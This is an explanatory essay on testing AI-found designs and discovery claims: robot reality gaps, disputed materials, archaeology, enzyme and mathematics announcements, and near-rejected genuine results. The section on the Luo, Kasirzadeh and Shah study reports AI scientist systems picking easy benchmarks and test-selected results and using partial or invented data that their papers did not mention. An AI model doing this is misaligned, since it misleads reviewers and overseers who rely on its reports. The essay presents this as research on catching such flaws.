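A trick in an old game should work on the original console, and a design for a robot, an antenna or a chip should work when built. Physical tests expose problems that a simulator leaves out or gets wrong, such as a robot's feet slipping or manufactured parts differing slightly from the design. A second simulator is less likely to reveal these problems because it often makes the same simplifications as the first.

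Roboticists call the loss of performance between the simulator and the real world the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a four-legged robot with eight motors. They ran an evolutionary search ten times in a simulator, scoring each candidate by how far the robot walked in ten seconds, and then tried the winners on the real robot. The winners walked an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but 411 in reality, a loss of 68%. Their distances were nearly equal in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 55 millimetres, but varied widely in reality, with a standard deviation of 425.

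### Where a simulator goes wrong

The robot's controller had only two adjustable settings, so Mouret and his colleagues could map the whole range. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of continuous walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator showed four main regions of high scores, while the real robot seemed to have one. In one corner of the map, the settings scored very well in the simulator and very badly in reality. But with many other settings, the robot walked more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as with hand-tuned gaits.

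The simulator was accurate for some gaits, but the search often chose others because it can't distinguish a good gait from an overrated one. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this error remains when the gaits are simulated again with fresh seeds. Mouret and colleagues mainly blame slipping feet and unstable gaits. Their simulator modelled slipping too crudely, and small errors grow quickly when a robot is always close to falling over.

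Their solution, the transferability approach, uses a few real trials to learn which gaits the simulator gets right. Every 20 generations, the researchers pick the candidate that differs most from the rest, run it on the real robot and compare its path with the simulated one. The software uses these comparisons to predict the simulator's error for every other candidate, based on how far the simulated robot walks, its average height and the direction it ends up facing. The search then favours candidates with a high simulated score and a small predicted error.

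With 40 candidates and 200 generations, the search runs thousands of simulations but only about ten real trials. The controllers it found walked about as far in reality as in the simulator, and farther in reality than controllers from any other method in the study, including one that evolved controllers directly on the robot in 20 trials. But they fell short of the best possible distance of about 1,500 millimetres.

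Ten trials can be enough because the simulator's errors are fairly easy to learn to predict. A rule such as "distrust any gait in which the robot jumps high off the ground" may catch many of them, whereas predicting how far the robot will walk requires learning much more of the physics. But because the method rewards agreement between simulator and robot, it also counts a gait that works better in reality than in the simulator as an error, and so can steer the search away from a genuine discovery.

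### Three printed robots

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, used an evolutionary search to design whole robots. The search started with 200 empty machines and added bars, motors and artificial neurons over 300 to 600 generations. It scored each machine by how far its centre of mass moved in 12 cycles of its neural network. The researchers then 3D-printed the bodies of three winning designs, each in one piece with the joints already assembled, so they only had to snap in the motors.

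| Robot | Distance in the simulator | Distance in reality | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

The real distances include a correction for the smaller size of the printed robots.

In the simulator, the Pusher went more than twice as far as the Tetrahedron, but in reality the Tetrahedron beat both other robots. If the researchers had built only the highest-scoring robot, they would have chosen the one with the largest reality gap and missed the one that worked best.

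Lipson and Pollack write that the machines "faithfully reproduced" their simulated behavior. Each did move by the same mechanism as in the simulator, but two covered much less ground. The researchers blame limbs that slipped on the floor, which means the simulator's model of friction was wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the Pusher's score therefore depended on a flaw in the evaluator. Its mechanism does work, though, so it would be misleading to call the whole robot an exploit.

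Running the machines on a rougher floor would test this explanation. If slipping caused the loss, the Pusher and the Arrow should go much farther on it, while the Tetrahedron's distance should hardly change.

### Machines made of frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) designed xenobots, tiny machines made of living frog cells. They used passive cells that would normally become skin and contracting cells that would normally become heart muscle. An evolutionary search arranged the two types in a simulator to find designs that travelled as far as possible in ten seconds.

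The first designs didn't transfer. In the simulator, they bounded along and spent 47% of the time off the ground, while the real organisms never left the bottom of the dish. The researchers added buoyancy and water resistance to the simulator. They also made the muscle cells contract at random times, so that designs couldn't depend on precise timing. The new designs touched the ground 93.3% of the time.

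Kriegman and colleagues ran the search 100 times, took the best design from each run, and put these designs through two filters before building anything. The robustness filter randomly changed the timing of the muscle cells and ranked the designs by how well they still moved. The researchers cite Jakobi's work as evidence that designs which resist noise in a simulator are more likely to work in reality.

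The build filter then removed designs that the team couldn't make. For example, living tissue closes small gaps, so any notch had to be at least 100 micrometres wide. The filter also rejected designs that were more than half muscle, partly to leave room for other kinds of cells in later versions. Failing the filter was therefore no evidence that a design was an exploit.

The team built six organisms from a single design and recorded them in 27 ten-minute trials. The organisms moved in the direction the simulator had predicted, and the match was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The researchers then turned the organisms upside down. The simulator predicted that they would travel much less far this way, and they did in 22 more trials.

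Turning the organisms over is a good control because it keeps the cells and the dish the same. It should have made little difference if a current had been carrying them. The researchers had also suppressed the cilia, tiny beating hairs that could have moved the organisms without any muscle.

The 27 trials came from only six organisms, so they weren't 27 independent tests, and the match was in direction, not speed. Inverting the organisms also can't show that the search was needed. To show that, the team would have had to build random arrangements of the same cells and compare them with the design the search found.

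### A satellite antenna and its conventional rival

Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and cover a broad range of angles at two frequencies.

The first design had four identical arms. During its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work straight along its axis, where the symmetry of the four arms cancels the signal. In less than a month, the team evolved a replacement with a single arm and built a prototype. Tests in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements.

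According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the team built two antennas for the original requirements and two for the revised ones, and one of the four flew. The first two were dropped when the orbit changed, so it would be misleading to call this a success rate of one in four.

The mission also had a conventional antenna from a contractor, which served as a control. The researchers mounted the antennas in pairs on a model of the satellite and measured them. Efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each type, and 93% with two evolved antennas. Linden and colleagues report that the evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

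Such a comparison is fair only if both antennas were designed for the same requirements, and the contractor may have designed its antenna for the original ones. But Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the two antennas evolved for the original orbit also outperformed the contractor's, so the change of orbit probably doesn't explain all of the evolved antenna's advantage.

Antennas may cross the reality gap more easily than robots because simulators can calculate radio waves accurately, and antennas don't rely on friction with the ground as walking robots do. The group also evolved an antenna for a communications satellite, and the antenna's laboratory measurements matched the simulation well.

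A team at MIT used the same kind of control in 2025. They used a generative AI model to reshape the parts of a small jumping robot, then built both the AI's version and one they had designed themselves. The AI's version jumped about 41% higher.

### Radio chips

In 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton used a neural network to design the metal patterns on high-frequency radio chips, then had some of the designs manufactured and measured the chips. The network approximates an electromagnetic simulator, which is much slower. If a chip performs worse than predicted, the cause may be the network's errors in approximating the simulator or the simulator's own errors in modeling the chip.

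Before manufacture, researchers can run the finished design through the full simulator to measure the network's error separately. Suppose the network predicts an output of 20, the simulator predicts 14, and the finished chip delivers 13. The network's error then accounts for six of the seven units of shortfall, and the researchers could have found it without making a chip.

### Choosing what to build

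A researcher can use software to discard designs that fail under realistic noise or that nobody can make. It is then best to build several of the rest, preferably from separate runs of the search and with different mechanisms. The Tetrahedron shows why the designs built shouldn't all be the top scorers.

Researchers can test whether a new design is an improvement by comparing it with a conventional control built by the same people with the same materials. They can also compare it with random designs made from the same parts to see whether the search contributed anything, since almost any arrangement of contracting muscle might drift across a dish.

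The number of random designs needed for comparison depends on how many evolved ones the researcher builds. If the search had achieved nothing, a single evolved design would beat 19 random ones by luck one time in 20. Printing 19 robots at Lipson and Pollack's average of about 17 hours each would take about two weeks. Building three evolved designs and three random ones takes only six builds, and all three evolved designs would beat all three random ones by luck just as rarely. The three evolved designs must come from separate runs, because close relatives tend to succeed or fail together.

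Before the test, the researcher should write down what the simulator predicts, including the design's path and speed, which parts move it, and what should happen if someone turns it over or disables a part. A design can travel the predicted distance by a different mechanism from the one simulated, but it is less likely to match several predictions by accident.

### When a build fails

A design may fail a physical test because it was built badly, and such a failure is poor evidence against the design. Linden and colleagues had trouble making branching antennas precisely enough, so they restricted the later search to antennas without branches.

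When a built design fails, researchers can look for the cause by measuring the finished object and entering its actual dimensions into the simulator. If the simulator now predicts the failure, the cause is probably the construction. If it still predicts success, the simulator probably leaves out something about the physical world. Building a conventional design alongside the new one also helps, because a workshop that can't make a known design work can't fairly test a new one.

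Building several copies of a design can make failure stronger evidence of an exploit. Suppose an exploit and a breakthrough are equally likely at first, as in the earlier example, exploits never work when built, and construction faults spoil 30% of builds of a sound design. One failed build raises the chance of an exploit to 1 / (1 + 0.3), or 77%. Three failed builds raise it to 1 / (1 + 0.3³), or 97%, if faults occur independently in each copy. If all three copies contain the same unsuitable material, the second and third failures add very little evidence.

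### When a build works

A design can also work for a reason that the simulator didn't predict. In the xenobot simulations, the muscle cells contracted at random times, but in the real organisms they coordinated spontaneously, which helped the organisms move. The organisms still did what their designers wanted, so they weren't exploits. But the simulator left out part of why they worked, so it could mislead the team about the next design.

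Physical tests also have flaws. A sloping floor could help a robot move, as the oscilloscope helped some of Layzell's circuits, and a design may rely on quirks of one copy of the hardware, as Thompson's did. Testing a second copy in a different place, with different equipment, can reveal these problems.

### The designs nobody hears about

Published success rates usually leave out designs that researchers discarded before building them. Lipson and Pollack report results for all three robots they built, but not how many winning designs they left unbuilt. Kriegman's team say only that the behavior transferred for "at least one design". Failures may also go unreported, as often happens with the kind of surprises Lehman and colleagues collected.

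The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a team starts with ten designs, filters out six, breaks two during construction, tests the other two and finds that one works. The success rate is 50% of the designs tested, 25% of those the team tried to build, or 10% of those it started with. Readers can interpret the result only if the team publishes the number of designs at each stage and the reason for each loss.

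### What building costs

Each of Lipson and Pollack's robots took 12 to 22 hours to print, while a single run of their search evaluated about 100,000 candidates in software. The frog cells needed two days before anyone could shape them, and shaping them with forceps and a fine electrode took up to three more hours. Manufacturing a custom chip usually takes months. Submitting an empty answer or renaming the objects in a puzzle takes seconds, so it makes sense to run software checks like these first and build only what passes them.

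The expense of building and testing a design is easiest to justify when a mistake would be expensive or permanent, as with an antenna that nobody can repair in orbit. When researchers already suspect a particular weakness, a simulation may be enough. For example, simulating the Pusher again with less friction might have predicted its poor performance before the 18-hour print. But someone would have had to suspect the friction model first, whereas testing the printed robot revealed the slipping without anyone having to suspect it.

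## Checking claims that an AI system made a scientific discovery

Someone who announces a scientific discovery has to show that it is both correct and new, whereas the designers of a walking robot only have to show that it walks. The claim can fail in three ways: the measurement may be wrong, the measurement may be right but misinterpreted, or the finding may be right but already known. More experiments can expose the first two problems, but they can't show whether someone else has already made the discovery.

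### Forty-one new materials

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In this lab, software plans how to make inorganic powders, robots carry out the plans, and more software interprets the results. They reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets, which they had chosen using calculations of which compounds should be stable.

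The lab used X-ray diffraction to identify compounds. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, and the resulting peaks reveal the structure, but two different structures can produce similar peaks. The calculations behind the targets describe ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In real compounds, two elements often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder.

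X-ray diffraction can help distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. If elements A and B alternate along a row of atoms at a spacing d, the row repeats every 2d, which produces extra peaks. If A and B are mixed at random, the average row repeats every d and the extra peaks disappear. The strength of these peaks is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in electrons between A and B. Molybdenum and iridium differ by 35 electrons, and iron and cobalt by one, so the extra peaks would be about 1,200 times weaker for iron and cobalt if all else were equal. Missing peaks are therefore good evidence that molybdenum and iridium are disordered, but almost no evidence that iron and cobalt are.

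Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) encountered both situations when they tried to make 34 predicted compounds, as reported in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. A hafnium alloy lacked the peak that ordered molybdenum and iridium would have produced. In two aluminium alloys, they couldn't determine whether the iron and cobalt were ordered.

Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's diffraction data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds were new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of the analysis, about two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and most of the rest had appeared in earlier reports. Other groups reached similar conclusions.

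The A-Lab team replied in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They rechecked the diffraction patterns by hand, reduced the count of successes from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57, and left four compounds as inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, and that they had counted partially disordered versions of a target as successes. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

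The two sides still disagree about how many targets the lab made, partly because they define success differently. The lab succeeded with most of its targets if a disordered version counts, but with far fewer if only the predicted ordered structure does. There is less room for dispute about novelty, because a compound that is new to a prediction platform may have been in the literature for decades. The correction supports a claim that the lab can make many compounds without human help, but not the original claim that it discovered 41.

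The definition of success matters just as much in the newer study. Of the 34 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make, six formed a predicted structure and ten formed a disordered relative of one. Counting all of these gives 16 successes, but the researchers count only ordered compounds that nobody had reported before, which leaves three.

The researchers also nearly claimed three known compounds as new. They had relied mainly on the databases to screen out known compounds, and found earlier papers on these three products only in a later, more thorough search. One of the three was in the main database of experimentally known crystals, but the database they used for screening labelled it "theoretical".

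### A compound in the reference data

MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, proposes crystal structures. To demonstrate it, Zeni and colleagues asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals and chose one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They made a disordered version and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals. Microsoft calls the material novel on its website.

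In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the material isn't new. Chemists described TaCrO₄, a tantalum chromium oxide with the same structure, in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972. The 1972 structure was in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of TaCrO₄ were in the model's training data.

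The formulas look different, but dividing each until it has two oxygen atoms makes them easier to compare:

- TaCr₂O₆ ÷ 3 = Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂
- TaCrO₄ ÷ 2 = Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂

In both compounds, tantalum and chromium atoms are randomly distributed over the same positions, and only their proportions differ. The compounds belong to a solid solution, a family whose proportions can vary continuously. A search for the exact formula TaCr₂O₆ would miss the rest of the family.

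The published structures also looked different because the two groups had described them from different angles. When one structure is rotated by 90 degrees, the oxygen positions in the two differ by 0.008 of the width of the repeating unit, which is less than the measurement error. Zeni and colleagues had expected problems of this kind. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes that their check tried to match ordered structures with disordered ones, but the check still missed this match.

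Juelsholt also found a fault in the published analysis of the diffraction data. Atoms vibrate, which weakens some of the peaks, but the analysis set the vibration to zero. Software that can't use vibration to explain a weak peak may change the proportions of the elements instead. When Juelsholt allowed for vibration, his model fitted the same data better and gave 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. He warns that these percentages could be wrong too, because Zeni and colleagues didn't describe their instrument. Measuring the sample again would help.

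Nobody had reported the exact ratio of one tantalum to two chromium atoms, which gives Microsoft's claim some support, but anyone can produce endless unreported ratios within a known family. Juelsholt suggests that a new ratio matters only if the family was unexplored or the exact proportions improve a useful property. Neither applies here, because the family was well known and TaCrO₄ has a higher bulk modulus (181 gigapascals) than Microsoft's compound.

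Juelsholt looked through MatterGen's other published predictions and found no more known compounds, apart from some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already identified as probable versions of known disordered materials. The case therefore doesn't show that MatterGen only repeats its training data.

### The Maya site that archaeologists had already mapped

In November 2026, Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, announced that his AI agents had found an unreported Maya site in Mexico. The agents searched NASA lidar data, which maps the ground beneath trees using laser pulses fired from an aircraft. Miotti said it took less than 72 hours to go from the idea to an official reply from the Mexican government, which didn't have the site in its database.

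Miotti claimed that his AI agents had found an ancient Maya site, but the archaeologist Sarah Parcak replied that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published it. A team directed by Estrada-Belli had analysed NASA lidar data covering 95,000 square kilometres for a 2025 paper, and he sent Parcak images of the site, according to *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026). Miotti then conceded that his agents had missed the earlier work and had "rediscovered it rather than discovered it".

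The agents were right that there was a site, so further checks of the lidar data would only have made the claim look stronger. The Mexican database was a reasonable place to look, but it omits sites that archaeologists know about and officials haven't recorded. A better first step would have been to find out who else had used the same NASA data and ask them.

A math problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom explained that "open" on his website of Erdős problems meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

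### An enzyme system and an unpublished thesis

A literature search can't find unpublished work, which makes it difficult to check the claim in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026).

Anthropic told about 950 copies of its Claude model to search a DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, they identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed that the gene for one of the enzymes sat beside a long row of regularly spaced DNA repeats, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing method. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, Claude then searched the literature for earlier descriptions and passed the candidate to Anthropic's scientists. The scientists'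 first experiments showed that cells copy the repeats into short RNAs.

Anthropic's claim was narrower than some headlines suggested. The company said that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a system. It also said that nobody yet knows what the system does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

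Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". His group says it had studied the system for four years. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he had used Claude extensively and had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into his private account.

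Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he can't show that it did. He says information about his research may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that people may have guided the search more than the term "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic had said that its scientists gave "only high-level direction", and it didn't respond to CNN's request for comment.

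Other biologists partly supported both sides. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that different groups often converge on the same result, but pointed out that four of the six people behind Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considered it a real shift that Claude received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting.

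The dispute involves three separate questions: who found the system first, whether the model had access to Mestre's work, and how much the scientists contributed. If Mestre's dated drafts describe the same repeats and protein, his group found the system first, although Anthropic could still have been the first to announce it publicly.

Anthropic could investigate the last two by searching its training data for Mestre's drafts and publishing the full prompts and logs. It could also repeat the original search with a model whose training ended before he uploaded anything. If that model found the system under the same instructions, access to his drafts wasn't necessary. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model may just be less capable. Until someone publishes such evidence, the overlap doesn't show that information leaked, since both groups could have noticed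 the same striking pattern in DNA databases.

### Ten results in mathematics

Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. They included better limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and a proof that some groups are not sofic. A group is a set of mathematical objects with a rule for combining them, and it is sofic if simpler, finite structures can approximate it in a particular way. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI also published a formal proof in Lean and the model's account of its thinking for each result.

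The main objections were about credit and novelty. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge said that the main step in the proof about groups combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

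Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI's announcement originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but the company later changed this wording. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper, but blamed the publicity. Miller's complaint is more serious because it concerns the proof.

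The objections show that the announcement exaggerated how stuck the field was and, if Miller is right, that the sphere-packing paper left out a source it needed to cite. Lean checks only a proof's logic, so it can't detect either fault. But the objections don't show that either result was already known. A theorem can be new even if every idea in its proof is old, and mathematicians regularly make progress by combining earlier ideas.

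OpenAI's later releases raised more questions about what outsiders can check. On 6 October it published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 came with formal proofs, that OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for only ten, and that it didn't say which problems the agents had failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, and that none of the three had a Lean proof.

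The number of failed attempts doesn't matter for a result with a sound formal proof, but it does for the other 245. If, hypothetically, the agents wrote a convincing but wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems they couldn't solve, and OpenAI's checks let through 1% of them, about 36 of the published results would be wrong.

Even a formal proof may not support the paper it comes with. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the accompanying Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably correct, but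 readers can't rely on the code to confirm the paper's argument.

That result also led to a dispute much like Mestre's. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advises on such releases has since proposed that companies publish all the prompts and reasoning.

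### What a finished paper can hide

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much such records help. It studied two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which propose ideas, run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers invented a task that the systems couldn't have seen in training, which was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They then tested for four kinds of flaw.

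The first problem was choosing easy benchmarks. The AI Scientist v2 could choose from 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty. When it saw no earlier scores, 18% of its choices came from the easiest level, but this rose to 47% when it could see the best existing score for each dataset. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

To test for data leakage, where a system learns from the test answers, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of those answers. Even a perfect rule should then score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. The code showed that neither of the two systems tested had looked at the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 had sometimes used only part of the data or made up its own. Its papers didn't always mention this.

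To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues let the systems choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy. They found no sign that either system picked the measure that made its results look better, but the choice often depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

The clearest flaw was selecting results after seeing the test scores. The researchers gave each system five finished projects and asked which was best, then swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that project before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A system that selects this way will report inflated scores because of the optimizer's curse.

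Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the flaws. For each type of flaw, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had that flaw. The table shows how often it was right.

| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after testing | 53.5% | 70.0% |
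| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. The improvement is large but may not fully carry over to real reviews. The reviewer was a language model with instructions written for each flaw, and human experts might do better or worse. The researchers also had to plant some flaws by editing the code and logs, where planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. Data leakage, which showed the biggest improvement, was one of the planted flaws.

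The reviewer with full records caught 78% of the flaws but also wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular flaw, the reviewer would correctly flag 7.8% of all projects (0.1 × 0.78) and wrongly flag 27% (0.9 × 0.30), so about 22% of its warnings would be correct. A warning therefore justifies having a person read the logs but isn't enough to reject the paper.

### How to check a claim

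These cases suggest a procedure that a research team could follow before announcing a discovery, or that a reviewer could follow afterwards:

1. Write down separately what the system found, what the finding means, and what is new about it. "New" needs a comparison, such as new to science, new to a database or new to the model.
2. Request the raw data, the code, the full logs and prompts, and the number of attempts. Analyse the raw data again with the most likely ordinary explanation, such as a known disordered compound.
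3. Search for the finding under other descriptions. For a material, this means searching by elements and type of structure as well as by formula. For a site, it means searching by coordinates, and for a proof, looking up the main steps as well as the theorem. Include old papers, since the ones that matter may be from the 1970s.
4. Ask specialists, starting with people who have worked on the same data or problem. They may know of unpublished work too.
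5. Search the training data, and anything users or staff gave the model, for the result and close variants of it.

Language models can help with the third step. The Erdős solutions GPT-5 found were not new, but finding them was useful because papers on the same problem often use different terms. But Miotti's agents also searched the literature and missed the earlier work, so a system's failure to find earlier work is weak evidence that its own result is new.

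An invented example shows how much it helps to ask specialists after searching a database. Suppose half of all claimed discoveries have an earlier report, and a database search finds 60% of those reports. If the search finds nothing, the chance of an earlier report falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. If specialists would recognise 70% of the reports the search missed, and they also find nothing, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.5), or 11%. Asking specialists who rely on the same database would help much less.

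If a claimed discovery matches a public document in the training data, the result isn't new to science, but the match doesn't prove that the model copied it. MatterGen might have proposed TaCr₂O₆ even without the three related structures in its training data. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without them. That test matters for judging what the model can do, but not for judging whether the compound is new.

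## Avoiding the rejection of genuine results

False alarms, in which researchers reject a sound result, are hard to notice because people rarely revisit discarded results. The best-known cases are therefore ones in which researchers nearly rejected a sound result but kept investigating until it made sense.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues published a method that lets a damaged six-legged robot find a new way to walk in under two minutes. Before any damage occurs, an algorithm called MAP-Elites builds a large collection of gaits in a simulator. It divides the possible gaits into a six-dimensional grid, where each dimension is the share of time that one foot touches the ground, and keeps the fastest gait it finds in each cell.

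One combination required the robot to walk with all six feet touching the ground 0% of the time. Lehman and colleagues, who include Cully, say the team thought this was impossible. When the search found such a gait, the team watched the video and saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The video was convincing because it showed that a leg can push on the ground with something other than its foot, which the team had overlooked. The evaluator ignored the first few tenths of a second of every gait because the team wanted to measure steady walking. Any foot contact before the flip therefore didn't count, but this doesn't undermine the result, since the elbow gait is steady. The gait also serves the purpose of the collection, because a robot with six broken feet might need it. Lehman and colleagues describe it only in simulation, so whether it would work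 on a real robot is still unproven.

Keeping every foot off the ground was one of the many combinations that the search covered automatically, though people often retell the story as if the researchers had set it as a puzzle for the robot.

### A solution that "cannot exist"

Mario Krenn, a physicist then at the University of Vienna, had a better reason to suspect an error, because his result broke a limit he had calculated. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes his program MELVIN, which combines virtual lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other parts into experiments and calculates the quantum state of the photons that come out of each one. The aim was to find new ways to entangle photons. Entangled photons share one quantum state, so measuring one immediately fixes the state of the others.

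Krenn gave MELVIN two crystals that could each produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning each photon could be in any of three states. Combining the pairs should give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. According to *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), MELVIN ran for about 50,000 processor-hours and found 21 different entanglement structures. Only one of its solutions had more than nine dimensions, with ten.

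In Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, Krenn recalls his first thought: "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist." He changed his mind when he understood how the design worked. MELVIN had put the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a photon's path in two and recombines it. This made the set-up equivalent to one with more than two crystals whose photon paths overlapped. The limit of nine didn't apply because it assumed that the crystals acted as two separate sources.

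Physicists had known about the effect of overlapping paths since the early 1990s. Suppose two crystals each produce 1,000 pairs of photons a second, and nobody can tell which crystal a pair came from. Quantum theory then adds the amplitudes of the two possibilities before squaring, which gives

pairs per second = 1,000 × |1 + e^(iφ)|² = 2,000 × (1 + cos φ)

The rate is 4,000 when φ, the phase difference between the two possibilities, is zero, and it falls to zero when φ is 180 degrees. MELVIN's design therefore relied on a real effect that laboratories had already demonstrated, which made a bug much less likely.

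The explanation also allowed Krenn's team to apply the method more widely. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) describes it and acknowledges that they found the technique by analysing the program's output. Scientists in China later built a version with four crystals on a single chip, in which either all four detectors click or none do. They collected data for more than 16 hours. This is good evidence for the general principle, although the chip didn't reproduce the original ten-dimensional design.

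Accounts differ on the dates. Scientific American describes Krenn puzzling over printouts in a Vienna café in early 2016. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Krenn dates the task to March 2014 and says he saw the solution when he came back a week later. Both accounts can be true if he took about two years to explain the solution.

This result is also easily confused with an earlier success, when MELVIN designed an experiment that Krenn's group had failed to find in weeks of work on blackboards. In a 2016 article in Scientific American, Krenn said that the program found the design by the next morning. In the 2021 article, the reported time was "within a few hours". The team had been hoping for that solution, so that success doesn't show how researchers respond to a result they think is impossible.

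Krenn has since worked on designs that are much harder to test. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer search to design instruments that measure tiny ripples in space. The existing LIGO detectors have arms four kilometres long, so nobody can quickly build a new design to test it. The new designs remain unbuilt, and the evidence for them comes from simulation. Testing part of a design at a smaller scale would strengthen that evidence, as would an explanation based on known optics, like the one Krenn found for MELVIN's result.

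### Strange moves in backgammon and Go

In a game, people can test a strange move by playing on from it. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. With some opening rolls, such as a four and a one, experts usually left a single piece on a valuable point where the opponent could hit it, hoping to secure the point next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost pieces.

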